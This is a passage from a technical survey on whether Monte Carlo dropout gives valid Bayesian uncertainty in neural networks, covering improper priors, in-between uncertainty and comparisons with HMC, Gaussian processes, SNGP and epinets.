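where the sum runs over the weight settings that the masks allow, q(w) is a probability and f(w) is the density of the target distribution. They call this the quasi-KL divergence. In the example above it is 2.39 for the weight at 2 and 1.04 for the weight at 1. Its gradient with respect to the weights is the one that dropout training already uses, so the repair justifies dropping the infinite terms and requires no change to training.

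The quasi-KL lacks some of the properties that make the ordinary KL useful. For example, it can be negative. For a single point at the peak of a Gaussian, the quasi-KL is 0.92 if the Gaussian's standard deviation is 1, and −3.69 if the standard deviation is 0.01. Its value therefore doesn't measure how good an approximation is.

The objective also can't safely guide the choice of prior. Its upper bound is now the log of the target's total density on the allowed points, rather than the log evidence. If every weight is zero and the prior keeps narrowing around zero, the prior density there grows without limit. So does the objective, although the network ignores its inputs and the true evidence stays finite. Hron and colleagues suggest that a bias of this general kind may explain why researchers usually have to choose the prior's width by trying values on validation data.

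Hron and colleagues also apply the quasi-KL to a problem with a known answer, approximating a Gaussian by another one confined to fewer dimensions. The best fit keeps the directions of greatest variance, as principal component analysis does. If the variances are 4 and 1 in two perpendicular directions, the best one-dimensional approximation lies along the first direction and has variance 4. That is a reasonable choice of direction, but the approximation shows no uncertainty in the second direction. They leave open whether minimising the quasi-KL gives a sensible approximation to a network's posterior.

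### A prior with infinite total probability

Gaussian dropout with independent noise on each weight spreads its probability smoothly, so it avoids the mismatch between point masses and densities. But its log-uniform prior, with density C/|w|, is improper. An improper prior can still give a proper posterior, as a flat prior on the mean of a Gaussian does after one observation. In *Variational Gaussian Dropout is not Bayesian*, however, Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2017) prove that the log-uniform prior gives an improper posterior whenever the likelihood is continuous and positive at zero for at least one weight. Nearly all networks meet this condition, since setting one weight to zero rarely makes the data impossible.

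Their example is a logistic regression with one weight, in which the probability of y = 1 is 1/(1 + exp(−xw)). The only observation is x = 1, y = 1. Multiplying prior and likelihood gives

C / ( |w| (1 + exp(−w)) )

which has to have a finite total area before anyone can scale it into a probability distribution. Near w = 0 the likelihood is about one half, and the area under 1/w between a small number ε and 1 is log(1/ε), which has no limit as ε shrinks. The right tail fails as well. Above w = 1 the likelihood is at least 0.73, and the area under 1/w between 1 and B is log B, which has no limit as B grows. The total is infinite at both ends, so the posterior has no mean or variance for an algorithm to approximate.

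One reply is to truncate the prior, as Neklyudov and colleagues proposed in 2017, since a computer can only store numbers within a certain range anyway. Restricting |w| to between A and B makes the posterior in the example proper, with a mean of approximately (B − 1.39) / log(B/A) when A is small and B is large.

| Smallest allowed size of w | Largest allowed size of w | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation |
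|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 72 | 176 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁶ | 36,000 | 130,000 |
| 10⁻³³ | 10 | 0.11 | 0.79 |

Every row uses the same single observation, and only the cut-offs differ. Hron and colleagues show that the mean can tend to zero, to any positive number or to infinity, depending on how the range widens. The cut-offs are therefore a strong prior assumption that would need defending, and using a more precise number format would change the answer.

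The training objective still behaves well, balancing a better fit against a penalty on precision. Hron and colleagues describe this as penalised maximum likelihood, which can work well without being Bayesian. On this reading, the strength of the penalty is a free choice, so Kingma and colleagues could legitimately divide the KL term by three. But the learned variances no longer have their usual interpretation as uncertainty about the weights. Later researchers used the method to remove most of a network's weights, and Bayesian arguments can't explain why that works.

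Gaussian dropout with one noise value per unit also has the support problem, because all of a unit's outgoing weights lie on a line, to which the prior gives zero probability. Treating only the noise values as random, and the weights as ordinary parameters, avoids this problem and gives a valid approximate posterior for the noise. However, it leaves the weights with no regularisation, and Hron and colleagues warn of significant overfitting.

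The prior is not a problem for binary dropout, because Gal and Ghahramani's Gaussian prior is proper.

### More data, same spread

A posterior narrows as data accumulate. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a dropout distribution doesn't, a concern that Osband had already raised in 2016. Their Lemma 1 considers any network trained with a fixed dropout rate to minimise

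average over masks and examples of [ L(x, y, θ, mask) + R(θ) ]

where L is the loss, θ stands for the weights and R is a regulariser such as weight decay. The lemma states that duplicating the dataset leaves the dropout distribution unchanged. The proof is immediate, since an average doesn't change when every item in the list appears twice. An agent that relies on dropout therefore can't distinguish between seeing some data once and seeing it a thousand times.

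The lemma, though, puts the regulariser R inside the average at full strength, however many examples there are. In the Bayesian derivation, Gal and Ghahramani's penalty is p l²/(2Nτ) times the squared weights, so with a fixed prior and noise level it halves when N doubles. Under that derivation, doubling the data while keeping the weight decay the same implies doubling the assumed noise variance, and twice the data with twice the noise variance should give the same posterior. The lemma thus describes a common way of using dropout, but not the objective that the derivation prescribes. Osband and colleagues themselves call it "somewhat contrived".

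Scaling the regulariser correctly doesn't remove the problem, as a model with one weight shows. The N observations equal the weight plus noise of variance 1, their average is 2, and the prior is flat, so there is no regulariser to scale. Dropout keeps the weight's value m with probability 0.9 and otherwise sets it to zero. For an observation y, the average squared error over the masks is

0.9 (y − m)² + 0.1 y²

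The second term doesn't involve m, so the best m is the observed average, 2. The dropout distribution then puts probability 0.9 on 2 and 0.1 on 0, which gives a mean of 1.8 and a standard deviation of 0.6 for any N. The exact posterior has mean 2 and standard deviation 1/√N, which falls from 0.32 at N = 10 to 0.01 at N = 10,000. At N = 10,000, dropout still gives a 10% probability to 0, which is 200 posterior standard deviations below the posterior mean.

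With a Gaussian prior of variance 1 and the correctly scaled penalty, the best m is 2N/(N + 1). The standard deviation of the dropout distribution rises with more data, from 0.55 at N = 10 to 0.60 at N = 10,000, because the prior shrinks the weight less and dropping a larger weight makes a larger difference.

Larger networks can reduce the spread by dividing the output among more units. If 100 identical inputs, each with its own mask, replace the single one, the standard deviation of their combined output is only 0.067. This spread depends on redundancy among the units rather than on the number of observations, N, so it is too small for 10 observations and too large for 10,000.

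### Learning the dropout rate

The natural reply is that the dropout rate is part of the approximate posterior, so it should also depend on the data. *Deep Insights* analyses this for linear regression, where dropout has an exact solution. If no input is always zero, the best dropout rate tends to zero as the amount of data grows, and the approximate posterior collapses to a single point, as a posterior should. This can't happen if the rate is fixed in advance, so the objection from Lemma 1 then applies in full.

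Choosing the rate d requires a term of the KL divergence that is irrelevant while d stays fixed. Each unit contributes its entropy,

H(d) = −d log d − (1 − d) log(1 − d)

which is largest at d = 0.5. The objective rewards this entropy and so pushes the rate towards one half, while the fit to the data usually pushes it towards zero. The influence of the fit grows with N and that of the entropy grows with the number of units. In the one-weight model the best rate is

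d = 1 / (1 + exp(N × 2² / 2))

The table compares the resulting standard deviations.

| Observations | Exact posterior | Dropout, fixed rate 0.1 | Dropout, learned rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.013 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.00009 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.60 | effectively 0 |

The learned rate makes the distribution concentrate, but far too quickly. After ten observations, its standard deviation is about 3,500 times too small. This happens because dropout can represent uncertainty about a weight of 2 only by giving some probability to 0, and the data soon make 0 almost impossible. It cannot represent the plausible values between 1.7 and 2.3.

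Dropout can also understate the uncertainty. When the 100 identical inputs share one learned dropout rate, the entropy term counts 100 times, and the best rate is close to 0.5 at N = 10 and about 0.08 at N = 10,000. The standard deviation of the output is then 0.20 at N = 10, where the data determine the output to within 0.32, and 0.06 at N = 10,000, where they determine it to within 0.01. The spread is therefore too small in the first case and too large in the second. Learning the rate makes the spread respond to the data, but the size of the response depends on the number of units in the network.

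Searching for the best rate in every layer of a large network takes too many training runs. Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, made the rate trainable by gradient descent. A binary mask jumps between 0 and 1, so it has no useful gradient with respect to d. They replace it with a smooth function of d and a random number u between 0 and 1:

z = sigmoid( [log d − log(1 − d) + log u − log(1 − u)] / t )

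where the sigmoid turns any number into one between 0 and 1. With a small t, such as the 0.1 in their code, z is nearly always close to 1 (drop the unit) or 0 (keep it), but it changes smoothly with d.

Gal and colleagues tested the method on points from a straight line with noise of standard deviation 1, using networks with three hidden layers of 1,024 units. As the dataset grew from 10 points to 10,000, the epistemic uncertainty fell and the estimated noise approached its true value. The learned dropout rates started near 0.5 in every layer and were still between 0.2 and 0.4 at the end, which fits the calculation for 100 inputs, where having many units keeps the rate high. The experiment confirms that the uncertainty moves in the right direction, but not that it falls at the right speed, because the researchers didn't compare it with an exact posterior. Osband and colleagues likewise note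 in a footnote that the method comes with no guarantee about its rate of convergence or its error relative to exact inference.

On nine standard regression datasets, the final version of Concrete Dropout had a higher test log-likelihood than hand-tuned dropout on four and a lower one on five. Gal and colleagues still set the prior's length-scale by hand for each dataset, using validation data. The method was more clearly useful where tuning by hand is impractical. When labelling the pixels of road scenes, it improved calibration and slightly improved accuracy. When balancing a pendulum on a cart, it matched the reward of an earlier system with a fixed dropout rate, and its uncertainty about the cart's movements fell as the agent gathered data. McKee, Crandell and colleagues (2021), in *Locally Learned Synaptic Dropout for Complete Bayesian Inference*, apply a related idea to a model of the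 brain in which each synapse learns its own probability of failing to transmit.

Choosing the dropout rate by the ELBO doesn't always improve predictions. *Deep Insights* compares the ELBO with the test log-likelihood for several dropout rates in networks with four hidden layers. With an assumed noise precision of 20 or 50, the two rose and fell together. With a precision of 10, dropping half the units gave a higher ELBO than using no dropout, but a worse test log-likelihood. The mismatch disappeared with a thousand times more data. This supports one of the chapter's explanations, that the prior terms dominate when a network is large relative to its data. Another of its explanations is that the dropout rate may be part of the model, in which case changing it changes the evidence that the ELBO is supposed to bound.

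### A finite set of functions

Le Folgoc and colleagues develop a similar idea into a general criticism. With P weights, each with its own mask, dropout allows 2ᴾ settings of the weights. The trained values M determine all of them, because every other setting is M with some entries replaced by zero. The distribution therefore has many separate peaks even when the posterior has only one. If the posterior has several peaks, dropout can't move its peaks to match, because their positions all depend on M. In the one-weight model the peaks are at 0 and 2, and only the one at 2 depends on the data.

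They demonstrate this with the ten-weight regression on which they also compared Gaussian approximations. Each weight multiplies a bump-shaped function centred at a different point. They drew the true weights from the prior, generated observations with noise of standard deviation 0.25, and gave every method the correct noise level. Dropout allows 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different curves in this model, and none of them was the true one, so the log probability of the true weights under dropout was minus infinity, as it was for a single point estimate. For the Gaussian approximations it was between 13.9 and 15.5. The KL divergence from the exact posterior to the approximation was infinite for dropout and finite for the Gaussian approximations.

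The comparison is less one-sided than these numbers make it look. The figures for the Gaussians are log densities, and a Gaussian also gives zero probability to any exact setting of the weights. A fairer test is how much probability a method gives to a small region around the truth. A Gaussian gives some to every region, but dropout gives none to a region without any of its 1,024 points. A finite set of samples from the exact posterior would also fail this test, but drawing more samples would eventually fill the region. More dropout passes would only repeat the same 1,024 curves.

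A large network has so many masks that the gaps between the points may matter little for predictions. The zero probability also applies only to the underlying function. Once the prediction includes Gaussian noise, every outcome has a positive density. The criticism of where the peaks lie is more serious because it applies to networks of any size. Having more masks doesn't make the peaks' positions informative about the posterior.

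Le Folgoc and colleagues instead describe MC dropout as using a different Bayesian model from the original network. In this model, each weight has a random switch that turns it off with the chosen probability, so the prior favours having many weights at zero. Dropout finds a single best value for each weight, but draws the switches from their prior without updating them on the data. Under this description, the lack of concentration is expected, because a prior doesn't narrow as data arrive.

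The switches resemble Maeda's shared masks, except that Maeda learned the dropout rates from the data. Gal also linked dropout to such models. According to his summary of his thesis, *Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2016), dropout can approximate the posterior under a "spike and slab" prior, which puts extra probability at or near zero. That makes dropout's peak at zero less arbitrary, but only for someone who believes in advance that many weights are close to zero.

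### The sense in which dropout is approximate inference

When the dropout rate, the prior and the noise level are fixed, dropout training searches among distributions that put preset probabilities on M and its masked copies for the one with the lowest quasi-KL from the posterior. This is variational inference in a weak sense, and none of the objections refutes this interpretation. It explains the form of the dropout loss and how weight decay corresponds to the width of a Gaussian prior.

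The derivation doesn't show that the spread across passes measures how much the data leave undecided, which a stronger sense of "approximate Bayesian inference" would require. The dropout family never contains a continuous posterior, whereas Bayes by Backprop can match a single weight's Gaussian posterior exactly. Longer training therefore can't close the gap between the dropout distribution and the posterior, and more passes only give a more precise average over the wrong distribution. The size of the gap depends on the network, the dropout rate and the data, and the derivation doesn't bound it. Reading the spread as epistemic uncertainty requires checking it against a better approximation of the posterior or against actual errors.

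## Does dropout's uncertainty resemble the true posterior?

For small networks, researchers can check MC dropout against HMC or the Gaussian process that a very wide network approaches. The clearest differences appear in gaps between groups of training data, where a posterior normally widens (in-between uncertainty) but dropout's spread often doesn't.

### One hidden layer

Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) proved in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* that the uncertainty of some dropout networks can't widen in a gap between training data. Theorem 2 covers networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs in which dropout removes hidden units but not inputs. In such a network, the variance across passes is a convex function of the input, so between any two points its graph never rises above the straight line joining them. The variance inside a gap therefore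 can't exceed the larger of the variances at its two edges.

The proof is short. With mask values zᵢ that are 0 with probability d and 1 otherwise, the output is

f(x) = Σᵢ zᵢwᵢhᵢ(x) + b, where hᵢ(x) = ReLU(uᵢ·x + vᵢ)

Only the zᵢ are random, and they are independent, so the variances of the terms add up:

variance of f(x) = d(1 − d) Σᵢ wᵢ²hᵢ(x)²

Each hᵢ(x)² is zero on one side of a boundary and rises as a parabola on the other side, so it is convex. A sum of convex functions with non-negative weights is also convex. The argument does not depend on the data, the prior, the optimiser or the dropout rate, so changing them can't produce in-between uncertainty.

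Dropout's uncertainty can be lowest in the middle of a gap in the training data. One example is a network with two hidden units, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), output weights of 1, and training data at x = −1 and x = 1. At x = 1 only the first unit is active, so the output is 1 if dropout keeps that unit and 0 otherwise. With a dropout rate of 0.05, the standard deviation is √(0.05 × 0.95) = 0.22, and by symmetry it is the same at x = −1. At x = 0 both units output zero whether or not dropout keeps them, so the standard deviation is zero. Replacing each unit with 100 copies, each with an output weight of 0.01, divides the standard deviation by 10 at every x, so it is 0.022 at the data and still zero in the middle of the gap.

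A convex variance is sometimes correct, as in exact Bayesian linear regression on the raw inputs. But exact inference in this network gives a different result. Suppose the two output weights and the bias b have independent Gaussian priors with variance 1, the hidden units are fixed, and there is one noise-free observation at each of −1 and 1.

| Input | Standard deviation under MC dropout | Standard deviation under the exact posterior |
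|---|---|---|
| 0 (middle of the gap) | 0 | 0.58 |
| −0.5 or 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| −1 or 1 (the data) | 0.22 | 0 |
| −2 or 2 | 0.44 | 0.58 |

The observation at x = 1 determines only the sum of the first weight and the bias, so the two are correlated in the posterior. At x = 0 only the bias matters, so the prediction is uncertain again. Dropout can't represent this correlation because its masks are independent and aren't applied to the bias.

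Foong and colleagues proved a weaker limit for mean-field Gaussian distributions, such as those used in Bayes by Backprop. Along certain lines through the input space, the variance at a point in the gap is at most the sum of the variances at the gap's two ends.

### Comparison with HMC and a Gaussian process

Foong and colleagues tested whether exact inference in a full network shows in-between uncertainty by training one-hidden-layer networks with 50 units on two clusters of points in a plane. They fixed the dropout rate at 0.05 and used the weight decay that Gal's derivation prescribes for the chosen prior, so all the methods had the same prior and assumed noise. They used 250,000 HMC samples and the matching Gaussian process as references for comparison.

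The two references were almost indistinguishable, and both gave much higher variance between the data clusters than at them. MC dropout and the mean-field approximation were as confident between the clusters as at the data. The Gaussian process here matches the network, unlike in Gal and Ghahramani's solar irradiance test, so the missing uncertainty must come from the approximation.

In a separate test, the researchers skipped the usual training objective and directly fitted a dropout network's variance to a target that was high in the middle. The best fit was almost constant, so it was too low in the middle and too high at the sides.

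### Deeper networks

The theorem applies only to networks with one hidden layer. Foong and colleagues proved that dropout networks with two or more hidden layers can approximate any continuous mean function together with any continuous, non-negative variance function as closely as desired. This holds on a bounded region and for any dropout rate between 0 and 1.

The construction gives two units in the last hidden layer the same value a(x) and output weights of +1 and −1. If dropout keeps or removes both units, the pair contributes nothing to the output. If it removes only one, the output shifts up or down by a(x). The pair therefore leaves the mean unchanged and adds a variance of 2d(1 − d)a(x)², where d is the dropout rate. When d is 0.05, a standard deviation of 1 requires a(x) = 3.24. In a network with one hidden layer, a(x) is a single rectified linear function and can't peak in the gap.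 If the network has another hidden layer below, a(x) can approximate any continuous function, including one that is high in the gap and zero at the data. Many copies of other units, with small weights, produce the mean.

The theorem covers only the mean and variance at each input. In the example, a single pair leaves the output unchanged in 90.5% of passes and shifts it by 3.24 in the rest, so the distribution of shifts looks nothing like a Gaussian with the same variance. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will find such a network.

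In the experiments, training mostly didn't produce uncertainty that resembled the true posterior. On the same two clusters, Foong and colleagues compared dropout's standard deviation with that of the matching Gaussian process at 300 points along a line through both clusters, for networks with one to ten hidden layers. Dropout's standard deviation was often about ten times too small between the clusters and somewhat too large at them. Adding layers didn't help, and the results were similar for random clusters in five dimensions. A narrower prior made dropout less overconfident between the clusters but more underconfident at them. HMC was practical only for one and two hidden layers, where it agreed closely with the Gaussian process, so the results for deeper networks rely on the Gaussian process as the only reference.

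Poor optimisation could explain this, so the researchers also started training from a good solution. They first fitted a network with two hidden layers to the Gaussian process's mean and variance, then gradually switched to the ordinary dropout objective. The in-between uncertainty disappeared again. They conclude that the objective is at least partly responsible. The form of the dropout loss suggests why. The pair of cancelling units has no effect on the squared error when a(x) is zero at the data, but its weights still add to the weight decay penalty, so removing the pair lowers the loss.

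### Dropping the inputs

Theorem 2 assumes that dropout doesn't remove inputs. If it does, the variance of a one-hidden-layer network need not be convex, but when a set of points surrounds the origin, the variance at the origin still can't exceed the highest variance among those points. The universality theorem also fails when dropout removes inputs, however deep the network is.

The reason is easiest to see in a network with one input, x. Whenever dropout removes x, the network returns the same output for every value of x. If the standard deviation is below ε at two values of x, the mean predictions can differ by at most 2ε√(2/d), where d is the dropout rate. At a rate of 0.05 this is about 12.6ε, so a network whose mean changes by 1 between two values of x must have a standard deviation of at least about 0.08 at one of them, even with unlimited data at both. For two arbitrary points in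 a space with D inputs, d becomes dᴰ, and the limit quickly becomes too weak to matter as D grows.

### Spread that follows the size of the output

In the two-unit example, dropout's uncertainty is largest where the active unit's output is largest. Verdoja and Kyrki (2020), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, derived the general relationship for a linear network that adds up K weights, each with its own mask, to predict one number. If the observed average is ȳ, training to the lowest squared error gives

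variance = K d(1 − d) ȳ² / (K − Kd + d)²

The formula includes neither the number of observations nor their noise, as in the one-weight model of the previous section. Verdoja and Kyrki checked it with K = 500 and 3,200 observations averaging 10. The table adds the exact posterior variance of the mean, which is the noise variance divided by 3,200 if the prior is flat and the noise level is known.

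| Noise standard deviation | Dropout rate | Exact posterior variance | Dropout variance from the formula | Dropout variance measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.0003 | 0.050 | 0.058 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.031 | 0.050 | 0.076 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.0003 | 0.199 | 0.214 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.031 | 0.199 | 0.249 |

A hundredfold increase in noise variance raises the exact posterior variance a hundredfold, but it raised the measured dropout variance by only 31% at the lower dropout rate and 16% at the higher one. Verdoja and Kyrki attribute these small increases to sampling noise.

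Because of the factor ȳ², dropout's uncertainty depends on where the measurement scale puts zero. If the observations are temperatures averaging 10 °C, converting them to kelvin by adding 273 raises dropout's standard deviation from 0.22 to 6.3 at a dropout rate of 0.2, even though the conversion makes the temperatures no less certain.

A bias in the output layer changes this, because dropout doesn't remove it. In a small non-linear network trained on noisy data with a constant mean of 0.5, the bias produced the whole prediction, and the other weights and dropout's variance went to zero. Without the output bias, the variance was constant and depended on the dropout rate. On curves without noise, the spread again followed the size of the output. Verdoja and Kyrki expect this effect to weaken when more non-linear layers follow the last dropout layer, and suggest limiting dropout to the inner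 layers when outputs vary widely. They also conclude that the amount of data doesn't affect dropout's uncertainty, but this rests on the linear formula, because every non-linear test used 32,000 examples.

### Curves with a gap

Osband, Blundell and colleagues (2016) made an early comparison in the appendix of *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN*, a paper on exploration in reinforcement learning. They fitted networks to 20 noisy points on a wavy curve, with inputs from 0 to 0.6 and from 0.8 to 1. They objected to three of dropout's results: the mean went far outside the range of the data in the gap, at x = 0.75; individual passes gave spiky curves that did not look like sensible posterior samples; and the uncertainty fell almost to zero where there were data. Networks trained on different random resamples of the points gave more reasonable results.

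The first two complaints are more persuasive than the third. A posterior over the underlying curve should narrow where there are plenty of data, even if the outcomes are noisy. Osband and colleagues acknowledge that the narrowing isn't necessarily a failure to approximate a Gaussian process, because any model that assumes constant noise could share it. Their evidence is also a single plot judged by eye, and they didn't compute a posterior for the network.

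Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, compared MC dropout more systematically with a Gaussian process and with a Bayesian neural network sampled by a form of HMC. The models were fitted to curves made of sin(4x) plus a random quadratic, with 15, 50 or 150 training points and none between −0.5 and 0.5. Both reference models became more uncertain in the gap and beyond the ends of the data. Dropout's mean improved with more points, but its variance stayed almost constant across the whole range. Raising the noise from a standard deviation of 0.05 to 0.2 widened dropout's band without changing its shape.

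A two-dimensional test gave a similar result. The training data surrounded a circular hole, so the models were not trained on the oscillations inside it. Dropout's errors were large inside the hole, but its variance was the same as outside, whereas the Gaussian process's variance rose.

Training from different random starts gave different mean curves, especially where data were scarce. When Djupskås and colleagues combined the predictions from several starts, the uncertainty rose in the gap and at the ends, much as in the references. Training without dropout brought the shape even closer to the references, so the variation between starts seems to matter more than the dropout masks. The 2016 paper on exploration suggests that dropout only perturbs a single fitted network locally, and Gillis and Trappenberg make the same criticism of variational methods in general. However, training several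 networks gives up dropout's main practical advantage, because each additional start needs a full training run.

The design limits what these tests can show about the posterior. The dropout network had only two hidden layers of 32 units (124 in the two-dimensional test) and a fixed dropout rate of 0.15. It used ReLUs, while the Bayesian network used the hyperbolic tangent and the Gaussian process had a smooth covariance function. The weight decay was the same for 15 points as for 150, whereas Gal and Ghahramani's derivation reduces it as data accumulate. Some of the fits were also rough. Over 100 random starts, the mean squared error averaged 0.38 on standardised data, where always predicting the average would give about 1. The experiments therefore show that an ordinary dropout network can give very different uncertainty from two common Bayesian models, but they don't isolate the effect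 of the approximation as the matched comparison with HMC does. Djupskås and colleagues want further experiments before anyone rejects the method entirely.

The single dropout rate matters because results can be very sensitive to it. In *Practical Deep Learning with Bayesian Principles* (2019), a rate of 0.1 worked best for image classifiers on CIFAR-10 but worked badly on ImageNet, a much larger collection, where the researchers used 0.05. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) found that the uncertainty also varied with training time and network size. A different rate could have changed the width of the band in the sine tests, and no theorem rules out a better shape with two hidden layers.

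### Choosing which examples to label

The missing uncertainty can make decisions worse. Foong and colleagues tested this on a naval propulsion dataset with 14 inputs and 11,934 examples. They started each model with five random examples, then added 50 more one at a time, always choosing the one with the highest predicted variance. The table gives the prediction error afterwards, averaged over 20 runs. A model that always predicts the average would have an error of about 1.

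| Method | One hidden layer | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, examples chosen by variance | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Gaussian process, random examples | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| MC dropout, examples chosen by variance | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| MC dropout, random examples | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

With one hidden layer, choosing points by dropout's variance tripled the error compared with choosing at random. The model's uncertainty hardly fell in clusters that had already been sampled heavily, so the method kept choosing points from them and missed other clusters entirely. Deeper networks avoided this problem, but choosing by variance clearly helped only the network with three hidden layers, cutting its error by about 10%. It cut the Gaussian process's error by around two thirds or more. Foong and colleagues picked this dataset because they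 had already seen such methods fail on it, so the table shows how the failure happens, not how common it is.

### Larger networks

In one respect, evidence from larger networks is more favourable to dropout, whose epistemic uncertainty usually shrinks as the training data grows. *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Rosso, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) measured this uncertainty, using entropy, in image classifiers with millions of weights and fixed dropout rates of 0.2 and 0.5. It typically fell as a power law, so each doubling of the data reduced it by about the same percentage. A GPT-2 language model trained on modular arithmetic showed a similar trend, apart from a slight rise with the largest training set.

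This shows that the linear formula, which doesn't depend on the amount of data, is a poor guide to trained classifiers. One possible reason is that softmax outputs vary little with the logits once one class's logit is much larger than the rest, so the passes agree more as the classifier improves. The result is still consistent with the lemma about duplicated data, because new examples, unlike duplicates, can change the fit.

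The fact that dropout's uncertainty falls with more data doesn't establish that it is the right size. Rosso and colleagues had no exact posterior to compare dropout with. They also found power laws for deep ensembles and sampling methods, but the rates of decline varied unpredictably with the design of the experiment. When they trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, an optimiser that looks for flat regions of the loss, dropout's epistemic uncertainty instead rose with more data. In a preliminary test on networks of 12 to 60 million weights, a variational method became more uncertain as the network grew, as they expected, but dropout didn't. They suspect this reflects a limitation of dropout as an inference method.

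Applied researchers without a reference posterior can still compare the spread of dropout's predictions with their actual errors. *Uncertainty-Aware Neural Multivariate Geostatistics* (2026) found that dropout's intervals contained the true values somewhat less often than they should. In *Predicting the Kinematics of the Cold Circumgalactic Medium from its Morphology* (2026), which applies a convolutional network to gas around galaxies, dropout's spread did not correlate significantly with the errors in predicted velocity, but it increased with the brightness of the hydrogen emission at each pixel. The astronomers attribute the missing correlation to large aleatoric uncertainty, which the spread of even an exact posterior over the weights would not capture.

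## Should uncertainty come from the architecture, the optimiser or several networks?

MC dropout needs only one ordinary training run, but the spread of its predictions can have the wrong size and, in gaps between groups of data, the wrong shape. Some alternatives change the architecture, some change the optimiser or analyse the solution it finds, and others train several networks. They need different amounts of computing resources, and their ranking depends heavily on the test.

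### Keeping unfamiliar inputs distinct

A Bayesian last layer can't detect an unusual input if the earlier layers map it to the same features as a familiar one. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) addresses this with the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP), which modifies both the hidden layers and the output layer.

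The hidden layers have to roughly preserve distances between inputs. In a residual network, each block adds a learned correction to its input, so h(x) = x + g(x). If g multiplies the distance between any two inputs by at most a, where a is below 1, the block multiplies that distance by a factor between 1 − a and 1 + a. Three blocks with a = 0.5 leave at least an eighth of the original distance, so two different inputs can't end up with the same features. To keep a below 1, training limits the spectral norm of each weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector.

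The output layer approximates a Gaussian process with a sum of cosines:

logit = Σⱼ βⱼ cos(−wⱼ·h + bⱼ)

The wⱼ and bⱼ are random numbers that stay fixed, and training adjusts only the βⱼ. The variance comes from the same kind of formula as for a Bayesian last layer, with the cosines as features. It rises as an input moves away from the training points in the hidden space. Cosines stay between −1 and 1, so the logits can't grow without limit far from the data the way they do in an ordinary ReLU network.

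Each training step updates the weights as usual, applies the limit on the spectral norms and updates a matrix that records how much data supports each combination of cosines. A prediction takes one pass, and computing the variance adds little computation. A later paper on the method, *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), reports that SNGP matched the accuracy of an ordinary network while improving calibration and the detection of unfamiliar inputs. However, preserving distances doesn't determine which distances matter. For example, two photographs of the same dog can differ in most of their pixels, while a small change to a road sign can alter its meaning.

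### Why one toss is not enough

As with the losses on single labels discussed earlier, we can't tell from scores on one prediction at a time whether a network has represented its ignorance correctly. For example, suppose one bag holds fair coins and another holds equal numbers of two-headed and two-tailed coins. Someone draws a coin and tosses it twice. The table gives the average log loss of three forecasts, where lower is better.

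| Forecast | One toss, either bag | Two tosses, fair coins | Two tosses, identical faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coin is fair | 0.69 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Every bias is equally likely | 0.69 | 1.45 | 1.10 |
| The faces are identical, either heads or tails | 0.69 | infinite | 0.69 |

All three forecasts give heads a probability of one half on the first toss, so they get the same score. They differ only in how the first toss changes the forecast for the second, and the two-toss score measures that difference.

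In *Epistemic Neural Networks*, Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021) consider a drawing that a network labels "rabbit" or "duck" with equal probability. The probabilities may be equal because people disagree about the drawing, or because the network has had too little training to recognise it. A joint prediction for two labels of the drawing distinguishes these cases. They prove that a model with a small log loss on single labels can still lead to decisions no better than random guesses, whereas a small enough joint log loss guarantees nearly optimal decisions.

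An ordinary network can only multiply its separate predictions, which treats the labels as independent. Osband and colleagues instead give the network an extra random input z, the epistemic index, and average the products:

P(y₁, y₂) = average over z of p(y₁ | x₁, z) × p(y₂ | x₂, z)

If the network predicts heads when z is positive and tails when z is negative, this formula gives the forecast in the last row of the table. If the network's prediction ignores z, the formula gives the forecast in the first row.

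### A small network with a random input

The epinet makes an existing network depend on z without retraining it. It takes the large network's features φ(x), usually from the last hidden layer, and adds two terms to the output:

f(x, z) = μ(x) + L(φ(x), z) + P(φ(x), z)

Here μ is the large network, L is a small trainable network and P is a random network whose weights never change. Before training, P makes the predictions vary with z. Training then adjusts L to fit the labels for every z, which cancels most of the variation from P where there are data, but the variation can remain elsewhere. Computing predictions for many values of z takes only one pass through μ.

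Training normally uses the log loss on single labels. The result by Bengs and colleagues still applies, so these labels alone don't determine the right amount of variation. Much of the variation comes from the scale of P, which someone has to choose, much like a prior. Osband and colleagues prove that in a linear model with Gaussian noise, an epinet approaches the exact posterior as the number of dimensions of z grows. The theorem requires random perturbations of the outcomes and a weight penalty that shrinks in proportion to 1/N.

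On ImageNet, researchers added an epinet with a 30-dimensional index to a trained image classifier. The combined model had a better joint log loss than an ensemble of 100 separately trained classifiers, with fewer parameters than two of them. It also beat SNGP and dropout, even after the researchers tuned those methods for the joint score. The log loss on single labels hardly changed. *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (2022) reports a similarly large advantage over a single network and ensembles in joint predictions on shifted images.

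The method's developers made these comparisons themselves, using the measure they designed the method for. In the test by Johnson and colleagues with several human labels per image, the epinet's estimates of its error were still too low.

### Sampling with noisy gradients

Ordinary training ends near one setting of the weights. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which Welling and Teh proposed in 2011, keeps the weights moving by adding noise to every step:

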